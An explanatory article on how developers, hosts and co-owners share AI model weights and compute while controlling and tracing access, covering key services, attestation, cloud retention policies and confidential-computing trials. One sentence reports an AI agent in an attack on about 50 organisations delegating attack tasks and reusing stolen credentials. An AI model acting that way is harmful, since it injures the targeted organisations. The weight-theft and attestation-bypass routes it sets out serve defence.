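# How several parties can share AI model weights and compute securely and trace each party's actions

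## What is shared, who shares it and what attribution means

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. They are usually the most valuable file its developer owns, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission, filters or monitoring. Developers therefore store the file encrypted. To run the model, though, a processor has to multiply the unencrypted weights with the user's input. More and more often, that processor belongs to another company, such as a cloud provider or even a competitor with capacity to rent out. Some proposals would also have several organisations own one model together. In all these cases, the parties need a way to prevent each other from accessing their files and to establish who was responsible if someone misuses or leaks one.

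A report on securing model weights by RAND (2024), an American research institute, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with a copy of the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). Those prices are two years old, but training a model still costs far more than running a copy. RAND knew of one certain case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model had leaked and could not be recovered, based on press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, which helps the defender a little because that much data is harder to steal unnoticed than a document.

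In principle, model weights could stay encrypted even while in use, through homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the technique as too immature for the scale and speed that large models require. For now, the developer has to trust whoever controls the machine while the weights are in use, or find a way to prevent them from accessing the weights.

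### The parties and their assets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three roles. The developer owns the weights, the host operates the machines, and the user supplies prompts and receives answers. Sharing machines adds a fourth role, the co-tenant. A tenant is any party that uses part of a host's storage or compute, so two developers on the same host are co-tenants. An auditor may also check, on behalf of the others, that everyone follows the rules.

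The parties distrust one another. The developer wants to hide the weights from the host and the user, and the user wants to hide prompts and answers from the host and the developer. The host has a less obvious interest in being unable to read its tenants' files, because it is hard to blame for a leak if it can prove it had no access. One company can also hold several roles, as a cloud provider does when it trains its own models and rents machines to rival developers.

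| Asset | Usual holder | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer, or joint owners | Run, alter or publish the model |
| Keys | Developer, or a key service acting for it | Decrypt the weights, or sign in the owner's name |
| Code that loads and runs the model | Developer, host or an outside project | Change it so that weights or prompts leak |
| Prompts and answers | User | Read the user's business |
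| Access records (who did what to which asset, and when) | Usually the host | Erase or invent evidence |

The last row is awkward. The party best placed to keep the records is often one of the parties under suspicion.

The table leaves out know-how because it is hard to contain and trace. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can gather its weights on a few guarded servers, while the techniques behind a model are spread over code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Partners who build a model together will learn from each other how to build the next one, and no access record will show what they learned.

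### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one tenant rents a whole site, so it has no co-tenants there and its remaining concern is the host. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced an agreement to use all the capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre, more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 NVIDIA chips. The host, SpaceX, is also a competitor because it owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google and Reflection AI, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026).

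More parties share a cloud that serves many developers' models. On platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services, customers reach models through the cloud company's own interface. The models' developers depend on the same storage systems, networks and administrators, and sometimes on the same processors. A developer may also use several clouds. Anthropic lists capacity deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Fluidstack, and runs Claude on three families of chips. The commercial pressure is towards more copies in more places, which is hard to reconcile with RAND's advice to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems.

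In a research pool, a public body or a group of universities owns the machines and allots time on them to teams that could not afford their own. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists providing such compute among the field's unsolved problems. A pool is likely to have many tenants who change often, so everyday disputes are probably about who used which hours and for what.

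In a rented site, a cloud or a pool, each file has one owner and everyone else is an outsider to it. Joint owners, by contrast, are all insiders, and the danger is that one of them uses the model in a way the others never agreed to. Reuel and colleagues suggest two hypothetical situations in which parties might want joint ownership. Investors might pool money for one model but have different requirements for its training, or state-backed institutes from several countries might do research together.

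An invented case combines most of these features. Three developers, A, B and C, each keep a private model at host H. They share 1,024 accelerators (chips built for AI calculations), which H assigns to whichever of them has work to run. They also jointly own a fourth model and have agreed that nobody may run or retrain it alone. A and B are therefore competitors on their private models and partners on the fourth, and H's administrators manage all four models.

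### Encryption, keys, hashes and signatures

Encryption turns a file into apparent noise that only someone with the key can turn back. When A encrypts its weights and stores them at H, they are encrypted at rest, and someone who steals the disk can't read them. When the weights cross a network over an encrypted connection, they are encrypted in transit, and an eavesdropper can't read them either. But while the weights are in use on an ordinary machine, they sit unencrypted in memory, where whoever controls the operating system can read them. Protecting weights in use normally involves special hardware that decrypts them inside a sealed-off area, where the calculation still runs on unencrypted numbers.

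Encryption reduces the job of guarding terabytes of weights to guarding a small key. A common type of key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes, which is short enough to write on a card. The encrypted file can then be kept in fairly ordinary storage. The drawback is that a thief who already has the encrypted copy needs only the key, so the size of the weights no longer slows the theft.

For this reason, developers often leave the key with a key management service, a system that decrypts on request and never hands out its own keys. In the usual design, one key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays inside the service, encrypts the first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a party that wants the weights then needs permission under the service's policy instead of knowledge of the key. Each release of the first key starts with a request, which can leave an access record. However, the record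 covers only releases of the key, not every use, because a machine that has received the key can keep using it without making another request.

A hash is a short string, typically also 256 bits, that a fixed procedure computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a different one. With a sound procedure, nobody can in practice construct two different files with the same hash. If A records the hash of its weights before the upload, it can later check that H still holds exactly that file. A party can likewise use the hash of a program to confirm which code a machine has loaded. Hashes are useless for tracing stolen weights, because a thief can change the hash by altering one unimportant weight, and the model will behave as before.

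Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other, which anyone can use to check that a message was signed with the private key. If A and H instead authenticated their messages with one shared secret key, a deletion order under that key could have come from either, and each could blame the other. If A signs the order with a private key that only A holds, H can show an outsider that the order was signed with A's key. The signature doesn't show whether A's management, a rogue employee or a burglar used the key.

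### Three questions of attribution

Attribution means establishing which party accessed the weights, used compute or leaked a copy of the weights. Each of these questions requires evidence from a different source.

H's scheduler, the program that assigns accelerators to jobs, records who used the compute. Its log might show that B had 512 of the 1,024 accelerators for six hours, which adds 3,072 accelerator-hours to B's bill. The log need not record which model B ran or why.

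Evidence about who decrypted the weights comes mainly from the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of it to decrypt weights, so that the developer can track down illicit uses. The log doesn't record access that bypasses the key service, such as when an administrator reads decrypted weights from a running machine's memory or someone finds an unencrypted backup.

The hardest of the three questions is whose copy leaked, because the only evidence may be a file on a public website. If A, B and C hold identical copies of the joint model, the file can't show which copy it came from. To prepare for this, they can put a different mark, called a fingerprint, in each recipient's copy. A fingerprint identifies the copy but not who took it. C's copy could have leaked through C's own staff, through a break-in by B, or through H, which stored it on its disks.

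Suppose the joint model turns up online. The fingerprint matches C's copy. The key service's records show that a maintenance account belonging to H opened that copy a week earlier, and the scheduler's records show that no accelerator was running a job at the time. Even if all three records are accurate, A cannot be sure whether H stole the model or someone at C used H's account.

Proof of this kind is more useful when a party overuses compute than when it leaks weights. If B overuses the accelerators, H can find out afterwards and bill B or cut it off, and little harm remains. The harm from leaked weights is permanent, since nobody can recall a published copy. Proof can then help recover damages and deter leaks, but it deters only parties that have something to lose. That is a good reason to put prevention first for weights, but evidence still matters because prevention has limits too. In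 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states. Some tools can both prevent misuse and provide evidence of it. A key service, for example, can refuse a request as well as record it. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline except when someone needs to load the weights.

### Where the question came from

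In *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind asked whether two or more parties could train a jointly owned model so that each has to consent to every use and every training step. They proposed model splitting, which gives each party a different part of the weights.

Later work on theft started with the case of a single developer protecting its model weights. RAND interviewed more than thirty experts for its 2024 report and addressed its measures to AI companies that want to secure their own models. The chief executive of Irregular, a security company, co-wrote the report. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* counts 38 distinct attack methods in it and five security levels for defending against increasingly capable attackers.

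Reuel and colleagues cover both concerns in one survey. They define shared model governance as distributing control over a model's training or use among several parties, all of whom must agree before either can go ahead, and they list it as an open problem that needs working demonstrations. Because it requires unanimity, the definition excludes a rule that lets any two of A, B and C run the joint model, even though such a rule would keep the model usable if one partner went bankrupt or stopped responding. The definition also covers only control, so the partners could satisfy it and still not know who leaked a copy.

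Parties like A, B and C can take four approaches. They can trust the host's software, staff and logs to keep them apart. They can use a processor with a sealed part that hides the weights from H and proves which code it is running before anyone releases a key. They can split either the key or the model so that nobody can run the joint model alone. Or each developer can keep its weights on separate machines, in the extreme case on the fully isolated network that RAND's Security Level 5 prescribes for stored weights.

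## Relying on the host to keep the parties apart

Most developers that put weights on another company's machines trust the host to protect the weights, with good reason. Good security needs a specialised team that watches the systems day and night. A large host can spread the cost of that team over thousands of customers, but a developer with fifty employees can't. The host also has a strong incentive not to read tenants' files, because customers would leave if they found out. An outside auditor can check once, on behalf of all the tenants, whether the host's staff follow the procedures it promises.

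Trusting the host also slows computation very little. The host's software checks permissions when someone signs in, opens a file or starts a job. After that, the accelerators compute with unencrypted weights just as they would on the developer's own machines. This approach works on any chip and for models of any size, whereas the alternatives need special hardware, the cooperation of several parties, or machines that may stand idle between jobs.

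### Separate accounts

Cloud hosts keep tenants apart mainly through accounts. An account holds one customer's files, machines, keys and user permissions. When someone requests a file, the host's software checks which account the request comes from and refuses it unless the file's owner has granted access. B's chief administrator can do anything in B's account but has no powers in A's, even if both companies' files sit on the same disk. Every request carries an identity, so the host can also record which account opened which file.

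Accounts work better for a private model, which has one owner, than for the model that A, B and C own jointly. The three could put the joint model in a fourth account, but whoever administers that account could run the model alone. They could instead ask H to administer it and to start a run only when all three have approved, but they would have only H's promise not to run the model without those approvals.

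Amazon Bedrock, part of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), goes further by shutting developers out of the accounts that hold their models, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The Bedrock team owns and operates these Model Deployment Accounts, with one for each developer in each region (a group of data centres in one area). After a developer delivers a model, Bedrock copies the developer's software for running and training the model into the account.

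This design protects customers from developers. If a bank sends prompts to a model on Bedrock, the model's developer sees neither the prompts nor Bedrock's logs. The design also separates rival developers by keeping each one's models in a different account. But developers cannot monitor access to their own weights, so if a copy leaked from Bedrock, the developer would have to ask AWS who had opened the file.

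| | Customer | Model's developer | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Sees its own | No access | Its software processes them, and staff may review some |
| Weights on Bedrock | No access | No access to the deployed copy | Its software loads and runs them |
| Bedrock's logs | Sees records of its own activity | No access | Writes and keeps them |

### What "zero operator access" covers

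AWS has long limited staff to the systems they need for a given task, for as long as they need them, and it says it logs and audits any access to systems holding customer data. In December 2025 it described a stricter design for Mantle, Bedrock's newer software for running models. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, the engineers deliberately left out every technical means for staff to reach customer data. The machines have none of the usual remote sign-in tools, so staff manage them through automated systems. New software needs a valid signature before it can run. The machines that handle weights and prompts also produce attestations, which are hardware-signed statements of the code each machine is running.

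If this description is accurate, a rogue employee can't copy a tenant's weights just by signing in. The employee would have to get malicious code through the signing process, which is much harder to do alone. But AWS decides which code to sign, so zero operator access protects tenants more against individual employees than against AWS as a company or a government that can compel it. AWS also describes the protection in terms of customer data, such as prompts and answers. The lack of operator access tools should protect a developer's weights too, although AWS doesn't say so explicitly.

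AWS has added exceptions to the promise. In April 2026, AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* still said that Bedrock stored no prompts or answers and that no human had access to them. By November, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* listed several cases in which AWS stores them. For OpenAI's models, except four open-weight ones, AWS keeps for up to 30 days any traffic that an automated classifier flags. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may read what the classifier flags. AWS may also review images that its software flags as apparent child sexual abuse material.

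None of this requires anyone to sign in to a machine running a model, because Bedrock's software can save a copy of the prompts elsewhere, where staff can read it. The claim about Mantle's engineering can therefore still be true, even though a customer might reasonably have taken "zero operator access" to mean that nobody at AWS would read its prompts.

Microsoft makes a more modest promise for its rival service, Foundry, in documentation last revised in October 2025. It also hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment and withholds customers' prompts from OpenAI, but it says that authorised Microsoft employees may review some prompts. These reviewers work from secured computers, and a team manager must approve their access when they need it. They look up individual requests by number and see only prompts that the monitoring system has flagged or that belong to a potentially abusive pattern.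 For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

Customers can apply to have Microsoft turn off human review and the storage that goes with it. An approved customer can then check that an attribute called ContentLogging is set to "false". This catches honest mistakes, but it is not independent proof, because Microsoft's own systems report the value. Microsoft also openly documents the encryption gap described in the previous section. When a customer fine-tunes a model, meaning trains it further on the customer's own data, Microsoft promises to encrypt the resulting model at rest only while it is not deployed.

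### Who gets to keep the prompts

Developers and customers disagree about whether anyone should keep prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for keeping them. Serious misuse can stretch over many sessions and accounts, and each request may look harmless alone. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't connect the requests. Someone using a customer's stolen login details is also hard to notice without a record of that customer's normal behaviour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) gives an example from one of Anthropic's threat reports. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

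Many customers had chosen Bedrock so that the developer wouldn't see their prompts. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which launched there on 9 June 2026, didn't offer that privacy. Under the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers who wanted either model had to select a setting called `provider_data_share`, which sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic for up to 30 days. AWS warned in its launch post that the data would leave its security boundary. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that a German user called the change a deal breaker, and that a user with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the privacy agreement that US law requires, as AWS had.

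Securosis, a security research firm, argued that Bedrock's neutrality had been its whole value. It also noticed that AWS described the data as leaving its boundary, while Anthropic wrote on its support page that the data was inside the customer's AWS environment. Both could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data inside that environment, but a customer's lawyers couldn't have used those two statements to determine where the data went.

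Securosis also complained about access records. Anyone with a suitable key could switch on sharing for a whole account with one command. AWS logged commands sent to Mantle under a different source name from the rest of Bedrock's activity, so a customer's existing alarms would have missed the change. Securosis said AWS's documentation did not list the account-wide command among the events it logs, and advised customers to check in their own accounts whether it is logged. AWS offered a policy that blocks the command across an organisation, but according to Securosis, AWS published the instructions only after the launch.

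InfoQ reported that Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models three days after the launch, citing a US export control directive. When Claude Fable 5.1 came to Bedrock in September, AWS no longer required customers to share data with Anthropic. Amazon's own staff would do the human review instead. By late November, AWS's *Data retention* offered these settings, from strictest to most permissive:

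| Setting | What AWS keeps | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | Nothing | Nobody |
| `default` | Whatever the model's own policy requires | AWS, but not the developer |
| `aws_review` | Prompts and answers for up to 30 days, if the model requires review | AWS staff, but not the developer |
| `provider_data_share` (legacy) | The same as `aws_review` | The same as `aws_review` |

The setting is the most that the customer permits, and each model has a minimum requirement. Suppose a bank chooses `none` for its whole account and `aws_review` for one research project. The research team can use Fable 5, and AWS keeps the team's prompts for up to 30 days. The same request from any other project fails with an error. If the research team uses the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps nothing, because that model doesn't require retention.

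Customers still need to read AWS's wording carefully. The June version gave Opus 4.8 as an example of a model whose data AWS retained, but the November version gives it as an example of one whose data AWS does not retain. The November version also lets AWS staff review any Fable 5 request, whereas AWS's page on abuse detection mentions human review only for flagged traffic. A cautious customer should assume the broader rule applies. AWS states that it does not share content with developers "today", but it still accepts the old `provider_data_share` setting as permission to do so. If sharing resumed, customers who had left the setting on would already have agreed to it.

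Like Amazon, Google Cloud kept prompts and responses for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days. But the policy faced commercial pressure. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Bloomberg's Rachel Metz quoted Anthropic's prediction that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI was offering zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

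Anthropic's compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, reached public beta in November 2026. An eligible customer stores its prompts and responses for 30 days in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. According to Metz, the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which periodically scans the stored data for signs of a sophisticated attack. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the customer receives a report, which according to Help Net Security contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the data behind it. On Bedrock, AWS runs the scans, and the data stays in AWS's environment.

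The scanning software has to read the stored prompts, so customer-held keys don't hide them from it. The keys do let the customer set the access rules, log who uses them and withdraw permission later. The same limit applies to weights, since A can withhold its key from H's next run but not from one already under way.

The compromise also leaves the evidence with the customer it might incriminate. If a customer's employees use the model to attack someone, the prompts that prove it are in that customer's storage, and Anthropic has only an alert. The arrangement works much better against thieves who have stolen an honest customer's login, because that customer also wants to catch them.

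### Sharing a compute pool

Bedrock's customers use finished models that AWS runs for them. In a compute pool, tenants bring their own weights and programs, so the host has to keep the machines apart as well as the accounts. Suppose B wants to retrain its private model at H. An engineer signs in under B's account and submits a job with a program, the files it needs and a request for 512 accelerators for six hours. H's scheduler checks that B has at least 3,072 accelerator-hours left in its allowance and queues the job with A's and C's. When enough machines are free, the scheduler starts the program with only B's permissions and records the job number, the account, the machines and the times.

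H next has to decide whether tenants may share a machine. If each machine holds eight accelerators, H has 128 machines and B's job fills 64 of them. Under whole-machine allocation, no other tenant's program runs on those 64. But if C needs only three accelerators for a small test, the other five in that machine sit idle.

To avoid this, H could give the spare five to A, or divide a single accelerator between tenants. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one chip into up to seven parts, each with its own share of the memory and processing units. Time-slicing is a cruder method in which programs take turns on the whole chip, with weaker separation between them. Both methods save money on small models, but they put rivals on the same chip. A later section covers how such separation can fail.

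Large models gain little from partitioning. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and each accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone need 25 accelerators. They therefore occupy four whole machines, with 32 accelerators in total, and the model can use the remaining seven for the working data of its users' requests. H gives up almost nothing by keeping other tenants off the machines that hold the most valuable weights.

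B's 64 machines constantly exchange intermediate results over network cables and switches that also serve A and C. H configures the switches so that B's machines can reach only each other and B's storage. A firewall on each machine wouldn't be enough, because fast AI networks often let accelerators exchange data without going through the operating system, where the firewall runs. H's administrators normally have a separate management network for restarting and repairing machines. It reaches every tenant's machines, so an intruder who gets into it could bypass the barriers between A, B and C.

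When B's job ends, parts of its weights may remain in the accelerators, in the machines' main memory and on their local disks. Before A's job starts, H's software should stop any leftover programs, clear the memory and erase the disks. If a disk was encrypted with a temporary key from the start, H can delete the key instead of erasing the disk. H can also restart each machine from a clean copy of the operating system, in case B left a program behind to spy on the next tenant. A machine that fails any of these steps should stay out of the pool until someone has examined it. A and B cannot easily check that H did all this.

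### OpenAI's model on a government supercomputer

The US nuclear weapons laboratories offer a public example of a shared computing pool that runs a private company's model. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia share Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos with 2,560 NVIDIA chips that each combine an ordinary processor with an accelerator. In August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the three laboratories, announced that Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research. NNSA (2025) called this a first for a government machine of its kind, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified the model as o3. OpenAI had earlier announced that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment.

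Here the developer is the outsider, because its model runs on a government machine, on a network that its staff presumably can't enter freely. NNSA's announcement does not explain how Venado keeps the three laboratories' users apart, who holds the keys to the weights, or whether OpenAI sees any access records. Secrecy rules could make it hard for the laboratories to share such records with a company.

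OpenAI gets protections that a commercial cloud can't easily match. Staff at these laboratories need security clearances for classified work, and they risk prison if they leak secrets. These measures make theft by an employee less likely and should keep most outsiders away. They would help much less in a dispute between OpenAI and the government, for example over whether the laboratories may run the model for a purpose OpenAI hasn't agreed to.

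### What the host still controls

In each of these cases, the host can technically read whatever its machines decrypt. AWS can remove login tools, Microsoft can require a manager's approval, and H can give each tenant whole machines, but each company also decides whether to keep those measures. A host's terms can also change quickly. On Bedrock, the job of reviewing Fable customers' prompts moved from Anthropic's reviewers to Amazon's within about three months. Both companies had announced their rules openly, and customers could refuse by giving up the models. A contract can require notice before a change and compensation after a breach, but it doesn't make it technically impossible for the host to copy a file.

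Audits only partly solve this problem. An auditor can examine H's procedures, interview its staff and compare a sample of log entries with what should have happened. However, auditors visit at intervals and rely largely on records that H supplies. If an H administrator copied A's weights between visits, a colleague might notice or an alarm might go off, but the administrator might have permission to switch the alarm off.

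A can check H's records by running its own key service outside H and comparing the key releases with the jobs in H's scheduler log. A release without a matching job would be suspicious. But if H copies the weights from memory during a job that A ordered, both sets of records will look normal. A tamper-evident log wouldn't expose the copying either, because it can reveal that H removed an entry but not that H failed to write one.

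## Relying on hardware that proves what it runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator while they are in use. It is meant to stop H from copying A's weights out of memory during a job. An H administrator who looks at the memory sees only encrypted data. The chip also signs a statement of what code it is running (an attestation), which A can check before releasing the key to its weights, instead of relying on H's word. This approach is called confidential computing.

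This hardware reduces the number of people A has to trust. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that a host would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to read the data or fake the results. But the protection also fails if a chip's secrets leak or if the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to certify chips. The argument is also weaker when one company is both host and manufacturer. AWS, for example, has its own confidential computing hardware, the Nitro System, so customers who use it rely on AWS's hardware to protect their data from AWS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that outsiders can't easily verify a host's limits on its operators, although the security firm NCC Group has examined AWS's claims.

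### How the chip keeps the host out

A TEE can hold a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Each time the TEE starts, the chip generates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the TEE keeps in main memory. The key stays in dedicated hardware that H's software can't read, and the chip destroys it when the TEE stops. The chip also disables debugging tools, which could otherwise pause the program and inspect its data.

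For attestation, each chip needs an identity that H can't forge. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

Suppose A wants H to run its private model. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and the checks that Trask and colleagues describe give roughly this sequence:

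1. A encrypts the weights on its own machines, leaves the key with a key service and uploads the encrypted file to H. A has to trust only its own staff at this point, but one forgotten unencrypted backup would make the other steps pointless.
2. H starts a TEE and loads a program that can fetch, decrypt and run a model. The program contains no secrets, because H could find them by taking it apart. A depends on H only for service here. If H refuses to start the TEE, A's model doesn't run, but its weights are safe.
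3. The machine measures the code, which means that each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it. A has to trust the chip maker for the lowest layers, because their source code is secret and nobody else can rebuild them.
4. The program generates a fresh pair of keys, and the chip signs a report containing the measurements and the public key. The report also includes a random number that A's key service has just sent, so H can't reuse an old report. A trusts the chip maker to have kept the signing secrets safe.
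5. The key service checks the report against A's policy. It confirms the signature, the random number and the measurements, and it should reject outdated firmware or a TEE in debugging mode. The accelerator supplies a report of its own. A has to trust whoever maintains the list of approved measurements, since one wrong entry would admit the wrong program.
6. The service encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it over H's network. H can't open the message, because the matching private key exists only inside the TEE. However, the service's administrators may be able to release the weights' key to someone else.
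7. The program decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted link and runs the model. A now depends on the people who wrote the program and its software libraries, because a bug could expose the weights.
8. When the job ends, the program shuts down and the chip destroys the memory key, which makes any remnants in main memory unreadable. A trusts the program not to have saved a copy elsewhere, and the accelerator's maker to have its chip clear its own memory.

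A also has to keep its policy up to date. Suppose A finds a serious bug in the program and releases a new version, but leaves the old version's measurement on the approved list. H, or a burglar at H, could start the old version, get a genuine attestation for it, receive the key and then exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

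Users can protect their prompts in much the same way. A user's software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt with the public key it contains, so that only the program in the TEE can read the prompt. Many services instead decrypt prompts at the entry point to the host's system and then forward them to the model. In that case, a TEE further inside the system may protect A's weights from H, but H can still read the prompts.

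### Who runs the key service

The key service can undo all the other protections, so it matters a lot who runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it.

The easiest option is to use H's own key service, in an account that belongs to A, because cloud companies' key services can often check attestations from their own TEEs. But H then controls both the encrypted weights and the system that can decrypt them, so A must again trust H's software and staff. An intruder who takes over A's administrator account could also edit the policy to grant themselves access, without attacking the TEE.

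A could instead run the service on its own machine, perhaps at a different cloud company, so that H no longer controls the decision. But A would then have to build a secure key service, connect it to H over an outside network and write the code that checks attestations. A mistake in that code could cause the service to accept a forged attestation.

The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key is never outside a TEE. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. Such a service is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage, and a service that keeps its keys only in encrypted memory has to stay switched on.

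Whichever of these locations A, B and C choose for the model they own together, they still have to decide who should be in charge. If A runs the service, B and C have to trust A not to release the key to a program of its own. Splitting the key among the three would avoid this. If C trained the joint model on ordinary machines, C also had an unencrypted copy before any TEE was involved, and B can't confirm that C deleted it. To avoid that problem, the parties would have to train the model inside a TEE as well, or watch C destroy its copy and trust that there were no others.

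### What the parties agree on in advance

An attestation identifies the code but does not show whether the code is safe. A measurement is just a string of characters until someone connects it to a program they have examined. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE.

Whoever turns the source into a runnable program could add something to it, so reading the source isn't enough. The best remedy is a reproducible build, which produces exactly the same file whoever runs it. A can build the program and publish the result, and B, C and H can each rebuild it and compare their files with A's. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest party who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution. Without reproducible builds, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, but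 this is slower and less certain.

NVIDIA's reference architecture asks for less. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the parties needn't give each other unrestricted access to proprietary source code. They agree on signed files, measured builds, permitted network connections, logging rules, the attestation evidence they will accept and the policy for releasing keys. NVIDIA suggests source reviews, outside audits or reproducible builds for cases that need more assurance, especially where code handles customers' data. It distinguishes seven roles, five of which matter most for the weights:

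| Role | Controls | Shouldn't have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Which program may receive the key | Customer's systems, stored data or operational logs |
| Customer | Who may use the service, where data goes and what to log | Unencrypted weights or keys |
| Host | Machines, network and launch | Unencrypted weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential computing software | Tools for measurement and attestation | Model keys, unless it also runs the key service |
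| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, the key service and its audit records | Administrator access to the machines, by default |

NVIDIA acknowledges that its design doesn't protect against a malicious program from the model provider, an application that logs prompts, a compromised administrator of the key service, side channels (clues such as timing that reveal hidden data) or physical attacks. The first two risks are reasons for customers to insist on a code review. The lighter rules suit A's private model well, because a developer that writes its own program already knows what is in it. They suit a customer of A much less well, because the customer would have proof that A's program is running but wouldn't know whether it saves prompts.

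A, B and C could also use a reviewed program to enforce their rule that all three must approve each run of the joint model. In an ordinary account, they had only H's promise to follow that rule. In a TEE, the program would refuse any request without three valid signatures. Each partner would check the source, rebuild the program and confirm its measurement before agreeing to release the key. H could still turn the machine off, but it couldn't run the model without all three signatures.

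### Key releases as access records

Checking attestations also produces better access records than ordinary sign-ins do. A sign-in shows that someone used an account, while a key-release record could show that at 14:02 the service sent the joint model's key to a TEE on a certain chip, running a program with a certain hash, under the policy in force that day. If the key service is outside H, H can't delete the entry. A can't easily invent an entry either, because it should include a report signed by the chip, and A can't forge that signature. The signed report shows only that a program was ready to receive the key, so the evidence that the service sent it still comes from the service's own log.

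Records of refused key requests are also worth keeping. If a machine at H requests the key with an unknown measurement, H may have installed an update without telling A, or someone may be testing a modified program. In either case, A can see from the record which chip made the request and when, and can ask about it.

However, even this record doesn't show what authorised code did with the weights after the release. If the approved program has a bug, a user at B could send a malformed prompt that makes it return pieces of its memory. B would then have part of the weights, even though the measurement and the key release were both correct. If the program has an open connection to a storage system, the weights could also leave that way while every record looks normal.

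The partners could partly close this gap by making the program keep its own log. The program would sign an entry for each run with a key that exists only inside the TEE, and the partners could confirm this from the source code. H could still block an entry from leaving the machine, but if the program numbers its entries, the others would notice a missing number.

### Two trials with rival secrets

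In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tested such an arrangement with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Evaluators want to keep their test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and developers don't want to hand over their weights. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used harmless stand-ins for the weights and questions. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset.

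Each side kept its file on its own servers and published a mock version in the same format, so that a researcher could write the evaluation code without seeing the real files. Both organisations then reviewed and signed all the code that would run, along with rules about the inputs, outputs and conditions for running it. They also had a shared log of the project's actions. The secret files went over encrypted connections to a TEE in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 accelerator. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the attestations. The program returned the results only to the researcher who had started the job, and then the TEE shut down.

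The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The transfer, the evaluation and the return of the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent nearly 27 minutes preparing and approving a test with five rows of data. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, give a looser figure of under two hours for the run alone. They also mention that Anthropic could see the institute's evaluation code, so the institute kept only its dataset secret. The researcher could see the model's full architecture. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser.

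The trial therefore showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and carry it out, but it couldn't show that either would risk a real secret. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* later acknowledged that this central milestone had still not been reached.

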